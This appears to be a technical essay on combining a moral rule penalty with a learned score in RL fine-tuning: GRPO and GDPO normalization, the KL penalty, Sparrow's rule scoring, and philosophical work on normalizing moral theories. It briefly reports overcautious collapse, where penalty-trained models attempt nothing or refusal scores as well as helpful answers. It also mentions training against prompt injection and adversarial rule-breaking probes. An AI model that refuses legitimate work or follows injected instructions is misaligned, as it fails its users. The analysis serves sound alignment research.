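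In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that summing hides the makeup of a reward, because responses with different mixes but the same total get the same advantage. This objection has less force against a blended moral objective, because a designer who sets λ to 5 has chosen to treat a rule-keeping response with a score of 1 and a rule-breaking one with a score of 6 as equally good. If that seems wrong, the problem is the value of λ or the decision to add the terms at all.

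Hu and colleagues see some value in a denominator that depends on how the rewards covary, because it reduces advantages when rewards agree and enlarges them when they conflict. Their method keeps this feature but replaces the covariances with correlations, so that a reward no longer dominates because of its scale. They tested it on agents that had to finish a user's task and resist malicious instructions hidden in the data. For one model with 7 billion parameters, a combined measure of usefulness and security rose from 31.4% under GRPO to 47.9% with their method on a benchmark not used in training. However, both rewards in that experiment were 0 or 1, so the result is weak evidence about terms on very different scales.

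Group normalization also weakens the case for ignoring rare violations. The steady relative decline calculated earlier holds only if advantages keep their raw size, so that a group with a serious violation has more influence than a group with trivial differences. Dividing each group's advantages by the group's own spread removes most of that difference in influence.

Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, found this when they trained a planner for self-driving cars. The planner's reward is zero if the car collides with something or leaves the road, and otherwise it is a weighted sum of scores for comfort, speed, progress and similar goals. After initial training on human driving, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation. In those groups, normalization inflated small differences in comfort until they were comparable to the difference between crashing and not crashing.

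| Training | Collision avoidance | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human driving only | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| Followed by GRPO | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Followed by GRPO with a fixed divisor | 97.3 | 91.9 |

The planner trained with ordinary GRPO made better progress than before but avoided slightly fewer collisions. When Tang and colleagues divided every group by the same constant instead of by its own standard deviation, collision avoidance improved and most of the extra progress disappeared. Both runs used the same reward, so the experiment isolates the effect of the denominator. It doesn't test a particular λ, because the reward multiplies the safety checks by the other goals.

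### The balance with the KL penalty

The third term in most training runs, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is usually based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If β is its coefficient, the best policy has a simple form, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use as their point of comparison:

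π(response) ∝ π_start(response) · e^(U/β)

Doubling both w and λ leaves the break-even gap unchanged but has the same effect as halving β. In the example of the kept confidence, A keeps the secret and has a total of 1, while B reveals it and has a total of −1. Suppose β = 1 and the starting model chooses B nine times as often as A. The reward multiplies the odds in favor of A by e², or 7.4. This isn't enough to overcome the starting model's preference for B, so the trained assistant still reveals the secret 55% of the time, even though the rule outweighs the moral score. With both weights doubled, the factor is e⁴, or 55, and the assistant reveals the secret only 14% of the time.

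With group normalization, doubling both w and λ leaves the advantages unchanged, because it doubles the standard deviation along with every difference between rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about rescaling rewards prompt by prompt. Normalization cancels the rescaling unless the designer applies it afterward or adjusts the KL coefficient instead.

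Vojnovic and Yun interpret the division as a change in the KL coefficient from β to βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With λ = 5, σ in the group of eight above is 1 if no response breaks the rule and 1.93 if one does. The pull toward the starting model, relative to the reward, is therefore almost twice as strong in the groups where the policy could learn the rule. As the policy settles on one kind of response, σ shrinks and that pull weakens.

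The KL penalty's effect also depends on where it enters the calculation. Lambert notes that PPO, an older algorithm, traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss after computing the advantages. If a developer moves the penalty into the reward under GRPO, the algorithm divides it by the group's standard deviation too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the resulting scaling factor for a reward of 0 or 1 as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on a prompt. The factor is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 99%, so the same β restrains the policy about five times as strongly on the easier prompt.

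### When the penalty is the whole signal

The penalty's share reaches 100% when nothing else varies. *RLVP* reports three training runs that had a penalty and no reward. In these runs, a model with 30 billion parameters learned to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks each step of a proof. The model lost reward for each faulty step and could gain nothing. Its success collapsed to essentially zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid faulty steps is to attempt none.

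Adding a credit for progress to the penalty prevented collapse in one run, which reached perfect success, but the other two runs still collapsed. Three reward schemes without a penalty did not collapse in any run. The paper treats the exact figures at this scale as noisy and bases its conclusions only on which schemes avoided collapse. The penalty was also unusually discouraging, since anyone searching for a proof makes faulty steps. A ban on betraying confidences would discourage an assistant less, because it leaves far more ways to be useful.

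Even so, a blended objective can drift toward the same extreme with w well above zero. If a scorer gives nearly the same score to every response in a group, perhaps because its probabilities have saturated, only the penalty distinguishes them. A refusal to discuss the subject then does as well as a tactful answer.

Penalties worked much better in *RLVP* when the agent also received a reward for finishing its task. In a test with real shell commands, adding penalties for destructive actions and credits for good practice cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. *RLVP* normalized the two signals separately. Task success was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% for agents trained on the task reward alone, a difference within the variation between runs. The agents also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so they hadn't become passive.

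A related experiment on software repair used a model that could fix almost none of the bugs. Every attempt earned a task reward of zero, so that reward provided no training signal, and the model stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode. With penalties for careless steps and credits for careful ones, productive actions rose to 6.5 per episode in one run and 11.4 in another, though the model still fixed no bugs. The credits rewarded some of those actions directly, but the penalized behavior also declined.

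## Z-scoring each term before adding them

In a weighted sum, the term with the wider spread can dominate training even if its weight is small. One remedy is to give both terms the same spread before adding them. Z-scoring does this by subtracting a term's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

z(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A response with z(s) = 2 has a learned score two standard deviations above the mean. The blended objective becomes

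U = w·z(s) − k·z(v)

where k is the weight on the z-scored violation. It replaces λ, which drops out of the formula.

The mean and standard deviation can come from the responses to one prompt, from all the responses in one training step (the batch), or from a running average over many steps. This choice strongly affects how much a rare violation lowers the blended score.

### Sparrow's running averages

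*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. One model, trained on raters' choices between responses, produced a Bradley-Terry preference score. Another, trained on conversations in which people tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed each rule.

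Glaese and colleagues z-scored preference scores and rule probabilities with a running mean and standard deviation, because preference scores are unbounded while probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The reward for a response was its z-scored preference plus the average of its z-scored rule probabilities, minus penalties for length and faulty formatting.

This formula gave preference and rules equal weight, but not necessarily equal influence, because an average of many z-scores varies less than each score does. If the 23 rule scores were uncorrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.21, and preference would supply 96% of the combined variance. If the rule scores were perfectly correlated, preference would supply half. Preference's actual share is probably somewhere in between.

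Glaese and colleagues left the formatting penalty out of the z-scoring and made it much larger than 1. A fixed penalty that isn't z-scored keeps its size and is easy to interpret. For example, a penalty of 10 would lower a response's total score as much as a drop of ten standard deviations in preference.

Running averages are a problem for Bradley-Terry scores because the scores' additive constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, but the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is then about 3.2, and dividing by it shrinks a one-point lead over another response to the same prompt to 0.32. Glaese and colleagues limited this effect by adding a term to the scorer's training loss that pulls the scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

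The experiment also compared versions of the chatbot trained with and without the rule scores. Training on preference alone made raters favor the chatbot over an untrained baseline much more often, but the chatbot also broke more rules when people tried to provoke it. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and so did adding hostile questions to the training conversations. The version with both had the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred it to the baseline. The rule term therefore influenced behavior after z-scoring, but the experiment had no version without z-scoring, so it can't show whether the normalization helped.

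The finished Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of hostile conversations. It did not improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that many of the raters who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules and may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke them. In that case, the preference score rewarded some responses that the rule score penalized.

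### Sparrow's formula for choosing a response

Training was only one of the places where Sparrow combined the two scores. To answer a user, it generated eight responses and showed the one with the highest value of

sigmoid(preference − average preference) × (product of the n rule probabilities)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root makes multiplying the probabilities much less strict, although a single probability of zero still makes the whole value zero. With 23 rules, a response that has only a 1% chance of following one rule, and is certain to follow the others, keeps 82% of its value. It ties with a fully compliant response of average preference if its own preference score is 0.45 above average, which in Bradley-Terry terms means that 61% of raters would choose it over the average response.

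Sparrow's selection formula subtracts the average preference score but doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so scaling up the preference scores would make rule violations count for even less. Combining reinforcement learning with this selection step still gave Sparrow its best results on both preference and rule-following.

### GDPO's three steps

GRPO adds the reward terms and then normalizes the sum within each group, so every term is divided by the same standard deviation. *GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from NVIDIA, normalizes each term within the group before adding them. In September 2025, Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalizing each reward separately.

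The algorithm, also called GDPO, samples several responses to each prompt and z-scores each reward within that group. It then takes a weighted sum of the z-scores for each response. Finally, it z-scores the sums across the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Without this last step, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

The batch step divides every sum by the same number, so it changes neither the order of the responses nor the balance between the terms. Hu and colleagues apply a correction for correlated rewards at this stage, which likewise multiplies every advantage in the batch by a single number. They present it as compatible with GDPO and don't claim that it always helps.

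*GDPO* shows how it differs from GRPO with an example of two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The advantages below are the values before the batch step.

| Total rewards of the two responses | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

In the last row, one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither. *GDPO* argues that this should teach the policy more than a difference of one reward does, and its method makes the advantage twice as large. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish the two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 for a difference of one reward and ±1 for a difference of two.

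A second example in the paper doesn't work as described. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. *GDPO* reports nonzero advantages for this group. But the z-scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the negatives of these for the second, so with equal weights each response's total is still zero. Two yes/no rewards that always disagree cancel out under any normalization unless their weights differ.

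### GDPO compared with GRPO

In its first experiment, NVIDIA trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The reward for format was 0 or 1, while the reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3. The results are averages over five runs.

| Model size | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | The same without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
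| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO on the sum | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The version with no division never learned the format. This may be partly because the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, but ordinary GRPO had the same mismatch and still reached 76.3%, so the mismatch can't be the whole reason. Ordinary GRPO may have succeeded because dividing by the group's standard deviation strengthens the signal in groups where only the format varies.

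The second experiment more closely resembles a rule competing with a score. It rewarded three models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping each response within 4,000 tokens. Each reward was either 0 or 1. These are the results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
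|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Before training, these models exceeded the length limit in 71% to 92% of their responses. Both methods enforced the limit but reduced accuracy somewhat. GDPO produced fewer over-long responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models on five mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is true of the length rule but too strong for accuracy.

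In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) independently compared GRPO and GDPO. They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing, with extra rewards for short responses and, in writing, for a learned preference score. GRPO had a slightly higher average over 15 benchmarks for two of the models (54.68 against 54.31, and 55.26 against 53.89), and GDPO did for the third (58.35 against 57.90). All the rewards lay between 0 and 1, so GDPO had less of a scale mismatch to correct.

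Ban and colleagues ran the experiment most like a blended moral objective, using GDPO to train image generators on a preference score and a checklist. The checklist result rose by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist result by only 6.8%. This is good evidence that z-scoring can let a learned score and a set of yes/no checks improve together, at least when the designer wants both to improve and neither has to override the other.

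### The size of the penalty cancels

Once a designer z-scores the rule penalty, its size no longer matters. Multiplying v by λ multiplies both its distance from the mean and its standard deviation by λ:

z(λ·v) = (λ·v − λ·p) / (λ·σ_v) = z(v)

Here p is the share of responses that break the rule, and σ_v = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of v. Penalties of 1 and 1,000 therefore produce the same advantages, so raising λ from 5 to 50 before a GDPO run does not make the assistant stricter.

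Only k, the weight the designer applies after normalization, changes the balance. If two z-scored terms are uncorrelated and both vary, the penalty's share of the signal is k²/(w² + k²), which is 50% when k equals w, 80% when k is twice w, and 96% when k is five times w. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) applies its weights after normalization, using GDPO to train a safety model on three yes/no rewards. These reward the model for correctly identifying how an AI agent failed, what harm could follow and where the risk came from, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

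Z-scoring also removes the effect of multiplying every learned score by the same positive number. Doubling the learned scores reversed the assistant's behavior in the example of the kept confidence, but it has no effect after z-scoring. This is the main reason to use the method when a designer has to combine a penalty with a scorer whose units are arbitrary.

Z-scoring also discards the size of a gap. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a short proof that any two different numbers become −1 and 1. (They become −0.71 and 0.71 under the sample formula, which divides the squared distances by n − 1 instead of n.) If the assistant samples one response that keeps the secret and one that kindly reveals it, the first gets −1 for its learned score and 1 for keeping the rule, and the second gets the reverse. With equal weights, both totals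 are zero and the assistant learns nothing. If k is larger than w, it learns to keep the secret, and if k is smaller, it learns to tell. These results are the same whether the judges prefer telling by 3 points or 300.

In larger groups, a gap counts in proportion to the spread of the group. The break-even gap was λ/w, but after z-scoring it is

(k/w) · (σ_s/σ_v)

where σ_s is the standard deviation of the learned scores. Suppose k = w, half the responses in a group break the rule, and σ_s is 1. The break-even gap is then 2 points. A rule-breaking response with a lead of 3 points outranks its rival, although the original sum with λ = 5 ranked it lower. If σ_s were 3, the gap would be 6 points and the rule-breaking response would lose.

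*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for mobile devices, does not normalize rewards separately, on the grounds that doing so changes each reward's effective weight and can reorder the responses. This objection is serious if the designer had a good reason for choosing λ = 5 in the scorer's units, but if the number was a guess, there was no meaningful order to preserve.

### Rare and common violations

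A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from the score of every response that breaks the rule. After group normalization, that amount depends on how many other responses to the same prompt also break it. These are the z-scores of the penalty in a group of eight.

| Responses that break the rule | z-score of each violator | The same, sample formula | z-score of each rule-keeping response | Difference between keeping and breaking |
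|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | −2.47 | 0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 | −1.73 | −1.62 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | −0.38 | −0.35 | 2.65 | 3.02 |

The last two columns use the population formula, which divides by n. If none or all of the eight break the rule, every z-score is zero.

A response that breaks the rule gets a z-score of −2.65 if it is the only one of the eight to do so, but only −1 if four do. So a betrayed confidence counts for less on prompts where the assistant often betrays confidences, which is where a designer would most want the rule to work. Rule-keeping responses partly offset this, because their z-scores rise as they become rarer. If seven of the eight break the rule, training barely discourages them but strongly reinforces the one that doesn't. The difference between the z-scores for keeping and breaking the rule is smallest when the group is evenly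 divided.

A running average gives very different numbers, because p is now the violation rate over many prompts.

| Overall violation rate | Difference between keeping and breaking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 |

In a group of eight, the difference can't exceed 3.02, but with a running average it has no upper limit. Z-scoring therefore counteracts the loss of influence that a fixed penalty has as violations become rare. With a running average and equal weights, the penalty's share of the signal stays at 50% as long as the two terms are uncorrelated and the average keeps up with the policy. Batch statistics have a similar effect when the batch is large enough to contain some violations.

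The penalty for each violation also shrinks as violations become more common. If the violation rate rises from 1% to 20%, the penalty falls from 10.1 to 2.5. A slow running average would delay this drop, but it would also delay the increase when violations become rare.

Rare violations also make the standard deviation hard to estimate. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling* covers a different training method, which compares slightly altered copies of a model, but it describes a problem that also applies here. When most rewards are zero, the standard deviation depends on a few nonzero values, and dividing by it carries the estimation error into the update. In a batch of 1,000 responses with a true violation rate of 0.1%, the z-scores of violating and compliant responses differ by 31.6 if there is one violation and by 15.8 if there are four, even though the policy is the same.

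### When the scores in a group are almost equal

Group normalization gives every group's learned scores a standard deviation of 1, even if the responses are practically equal in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the small differences in the second group are scorer errors, the policy learns from them as strongly as from the large differences in the first.

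In that paper's test, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a constant 6, without dividing by the standard deviation, gave faster improvement and higher peak rewards. The paper still describes the division as reasonable for pass/fail rewards, which have no fine gradations to distort. That suggests z-scoring the violation is less risky than z-scoring the learned score.

Leng and colleagues show how large the distortion can be. Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct and one has a lower length reward than the rest. Under the sample formula, that response gets −2.47 whether its reward is lower by 0.5 or by 0.01. If four of the eight are instead wrong and also receive no length reward, each wrong response gets −1.87 for both failures together, a smaller penalty than the correct response gets for even a trivial difference in length. Near the end of one of their GDPO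 runs, every response was correct in 16% of the mathematics groups used for the update.

Tang and colleagues' driving planner had trouble when most of its groups contained no safety violation. A blended moral objective would have the same problem once the assistant usually kept confidences.

Summing first and then normalizing can also amplify noise, but in different groups. In the earlier example with learned scores of 1.0, 1.1, 6.0 and 6.1, the penalty almost canceled the advantage of the higher scores, and GRPO magnified the small differences that remained. If the designer z-scores each term first and weights them equally, the sums are about −0.02 and 0.02, and the batch step leaves them small as long as other groups have larger sums. But if seven responses keep the rule with nearly identical learned scores and one breaks it, GRPO's shared denominator keeps the noise in those scores small,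 while separate z-scoring makes it as influential as the violation.

Chen and colleagues, who use GDPO, rely on ε, a small constant in the denominator, to stabilize a reward that barely varies within a group. This helps only when the reward's standard deviation is about as small as ε. With ε = 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the result is 99% of what it would be without ε. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* uses a stronger safeguard for its summed reward. Once the agent succeeds at nearly every attempt, the denominator can't fall below √(p(1 − p)), where p is a chosen success rate. If p were 0.9, the minimum would be 0.3, and a group with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have one of about 0.03 after scaling, instead of 1. A designer could set the same kind of minimum for the standard deviation of a learned moral score.

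### When one term is supposed to dominate

Equal spread is a poor starting point if the designer wants one term to matter more than the rest. Verma (2026) reports a failure of this kind in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, from a project that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward combined answer accuracy, support from the retrieved text, search cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. In the most successful version, the other four terms counted only to the extent that the answer was correct.

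Verma then tried four variants of z-scoring each part within the group. Verma also calls this method GDPO, but its design is different from NVIDIA's. The first variant, with all five parts, did no better than the earlier version, and the second was unstable and crashed. The third ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

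Verma concludes that z-scoring diluted the signal from accuracy. The arithmetic supports this, since five uncorrelated parts with equal weights would each supply 20% of the variance. Verma also blames correlations between the parts, which made their effects partly cancel. This could explain the effect of the search penalty, because an agent that searches more tends to answer better but also incurs a larger penalty. Parts that improve together, such as accuracy and support from the text, would reinforce each other instead.

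The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of z-scoring, because the successful version also used Clip-Cov, a technique that stops a model's outputs from becoming too uniform. Two of the four variants also ended in technical failures. The results are therefore better evidence that this particular recipe failed on this task than that separate normalization fails in general.

Leng and colleagues tested dilution in a more controlled way by running GDPO with and without the extra rewards for length and preference. Removing them raised mathematics scores by more than seven points on all three models, so the extra rewards had been weakening the effect of the main one. But it also lowered writing scores by more than four points. Halving the weights of the extra rewards produced a much smaller mathematics gain than removing them. In a group where every answer is correct, only the extra reward varies,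 so it determines the order of the responses at any weight above zero.

These results are compatible with NVIDIA's because the intended priorities differ. A tool call is useless if its format is wrong, so it made sense to give format and correctness equal weight, and z-scoring helped the weaker signal. Verma wanted accuracy to come first and the other parts to refine it. A rule against betraying confidences that is meant to override the moral score is more like Verma's accuracy reward. Z-scoring the rule's penalty with k = w would remove the priority the designer tried to express with a large λ.

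The obvious correction is to raise k, though *GDPO* provides evidence that small changes in weight can have little effect. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, NVIDIA's researchers lowered the weight on the length rule from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of over-long AIME responses moved by only 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points, and rose clearly only when the weight reached 0.25. The researchers attribute this to the length rule being much easier to satisfy than correctness. The weights had a more predictable effect when the length reward was conditional on a correct answer. A moral rule that an assistant can satisfy by refusing to talk is also easy, so a modest change in k might have equally little effect.

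## Whether equal variance gives moral views an equal say

Z-scoring a rule penalty and a learned moral score and then weighting them equally decides how much a rule should count against everything else the scorer has learned to value. That is a moral choice, though it may look like a neutral default. Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right.

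### Expected choiceworthiness and its units

A person in this position has a credence in each theory, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory gives every option a choiceworthiness, a number for how strong the reasons to choose it are. One common proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness by picking the option with the highest value of

C₁·W₁(option) + C₂·W₂(option) + …

where C is the credence in a theory and W is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory. The blended objective w·s − λ·v has the same form, with the learned score and the rule in place of the theories.

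The sum depends on the units of W. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine one theory measured in utils and another in micro-utils. The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same moral differences, so it determines almost every decision, even at a low credence.

They illustrate the problem with a runaway trolley that will hit five people unless the agent switches it to a track where it will hit one. A utilitarian view that counts people harmed gives −1 to switching and −5 to doing nothing. A deontological view, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes and gives −1 to switching and 0 to doing nothing. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the expected values are −1 for switching and −3 for doing nothing, so the agent should switch.

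Multiplying the deontological values by 10 doesn't change how the deontological view ranks all options and gambles, but it lowers the expected value of switching to −4.6, so the agent should do nothing. The view itself doesn't determine which set of numbers is right.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) starts from a principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman use a version called Proportional Say, in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units.

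The principle is meant to stop one theory from dominating by default. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by average well-being, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. If the stakes are set equal for both theories in a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines nearly every decision about population in a world of billions, even at a low credence. If the stakes are instead set equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines nearly every decision.

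### Two arguments for equal variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, which means comparing theories by their z-scores. Their first argument treats each theory as a point in n-dimensional space, where each coordinate is the value the theory gives to one of n options. Theories that value every option equally have no influence on any decision, and they all lie on one straight line. A theory's distance from that line can therefore measure its influence.

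With two options, a theory that assigns them values of −4 and 1 is 3.54 from the line where both options have equal value. A theory that assigns them 3 and 4 is 0.71 from that line, so the first theory has five times the say of the second. For n options, the distance is √n times the standard deviation. The published proof leaves out the √n, which makes no difference when all theories evaluate the same set of options. Dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation puts every theory at the same distance.

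This argument depends on what counts as distance. If distance means the largest difference on any one option, the same reasoning supports giving all theories the same range. If it means the sum of the differences, the reasoning supports equalizing the average distance from the median. By the paper's own account, Euclidean distance isn't obviously the correct measure here.

The second argument comes from voting theory. Suppose we add a tiny amount of credence in one theory to a decision, without knowing how the rest is divided. The chance that this tips the choice from option B to option A is proportional to the gap between that theory's scores for A and B. By the theory's own standard, the benefit of tipping the choice is also proportional to the gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is proportional to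 the variance. Theories with equal variance therefore get the same expected benefit from the same small addition of credence.

The proof assumes almost no knowledge of the other theories. A designer usually knows more, for instance that the scorer and the rule penalize many of the same responses.

### Range and other rivals

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart proposed equalizing ranges, so that in any situation the best option counts as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), Sepielli objects that this choice is arbitrary and that it makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available.

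MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a case in which giving theories equal ranges gives one theory far too much power. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a view that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. Equal ranges make the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. This holds even if her credence in the absolutist view is only 0.000001%.

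A third method divides by the difference between the best attainable value and the average one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about joint work with the same three philosophers, presents it as the most appealing method, because an agent's purpose is to move from a random policy to the best one. But the method gives mirror-image theories different divisors. The divisor is 1 if 99 options are worth 0 and one is worth −100, but 99 if that one is worth +100.

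A rule penalty resembles the absolutist view because it sorts all responses into two classes. The next table compares the methods when a rule and a learned score have equal weights. It assumes 1,000 responses with bell-shaped scores, where the best and worst scores are typically about 6.5 standard deviations apart. Each entry is a break-even gap, measured in standard deviations of the learned score.

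| Share of responses that break the rule | Equal variance | Equal range | Equal difference between best and average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 6.5 | 320 |

Equal variance is the most lenient method when violations are common, but it is stricter than equal range when they are rare. So it keeps the absolutist view from dominating Sophie's decision only if forbidden options make up a fair share of the options considered.

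Equal variance also depends on how one counts options. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example with four options in which two theories both have a variance of 54. Splitting the last option into two identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence although nothing morally important has changed. Splitting options this way does not change a theory's range, which the blog post counts in range's favor.

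The book's remedy is to give each option a size, so that splitting an option in two does not change how much it counts in total. In training, the natural size for a response is the probability that the policy produces it, but that probability changes as the policy learns. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject sizes that change with the agent's own decisions and use fixed prior probabilities instead.

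### When one view has more at stake

Some philosophers reject equal say altogether. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, argues that it is implausible to treat theories equally when they have different amounts at stake. A theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, an accurate calculation should reflect that.

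*Moral Uncertainty* develops the objection with two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals at half the value of a human.

| Outcome | Humans only | Humans and animals |
|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

Normalizing to equal variance makes a human life count for 4.6 times as much on the first view as on the second, because their original standard deviations are about 47 and 216. This rules out the natural reading, that both views value humans equally and the second also values animals, and it implies that someone who came to care about animals would have to care less about people.

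The book also describes Meursault, who gradually stops believing in the value of art, then of other people, and finally of his own happiness. It seems he could think that less and less matters. But with equal variance, his remaining values become more important to make up for each one he loses, until he loses the last and nothing matters.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that equal variance is the wrong account of how theories actually compare, but they still recommend it as a way to decide when theories have no common scale. The parts of a blended moral objective also lack a common scale when the designer only guessed λ.

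### One decision or many

A designer can equalize variance within each decision, as group normalization does, or on average over many decisions, which running averages come closer to doing.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favor averaging, partly because normalizing each decision separately can lead to circular choices. With only two options, every theory's z-scores are 1 and −1, so the option with more total credence behind it wins. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories, which rank three options C > B > A, A > C > B and B > A > C, respectively. Choosing between two options at a time, the agent picks B over A (with 0.7 of the credence), C over B (0.7) and A over C (0.6).

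Normalizing each decision separately also hides differences in stakes. A decision about a lie might matter far more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian, but z-scores computed within that decision remove the difference. *Moral Uncertainty* still leans toward separate normalization, because nobody knows how an option compares with every option they might face. This is less of a problem in training, where developers can keep statistics over thousands of prompts.

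### Voting in trolley gridworlds

Ecoffet and Lehman turned these ideas into algorithms and tested them in small simulated worlds based on trolley problems. The number of people on the main track, X, varied from 1 to 10.

In their first method, Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory, and all the networks get the same voting budget for an episode. At each step, each network spends part of its budget on votes for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to vote in whatever way best advances its theory.

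This gives the theories equal budgets, but the networks learn to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, each network puts its whole budget on its favorite action, so the theory with more credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. When an episode contains two trolley problems and the stakes of the second are unknown, the networks sometimes save votes, so the outcome depends somewhat on the stakes.

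Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley toward two people, or do nothing. In that order, the utilitarian values were −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological values were −4, −1 and 0. Switching is tolerable on both views, but the agent never chose it, apart from minor artifacts. Training was also often unstable.

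Their second method, variance voting, removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here Qᵢ(s,a) is the predicted total choiceworthiness, under theory i, of taking action a in state s and then following the compromise policy. The mean of Qᵢ over the available actions is μᵢ(s), and σᵢ² is the variance across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. The constant ε, set at 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero. Ecoffet and Lehman show that Nash voting leads to the same formula if each network must vote in proportion to its theory's values, votes have a quadratic cost, and the sequence of states is fixed.

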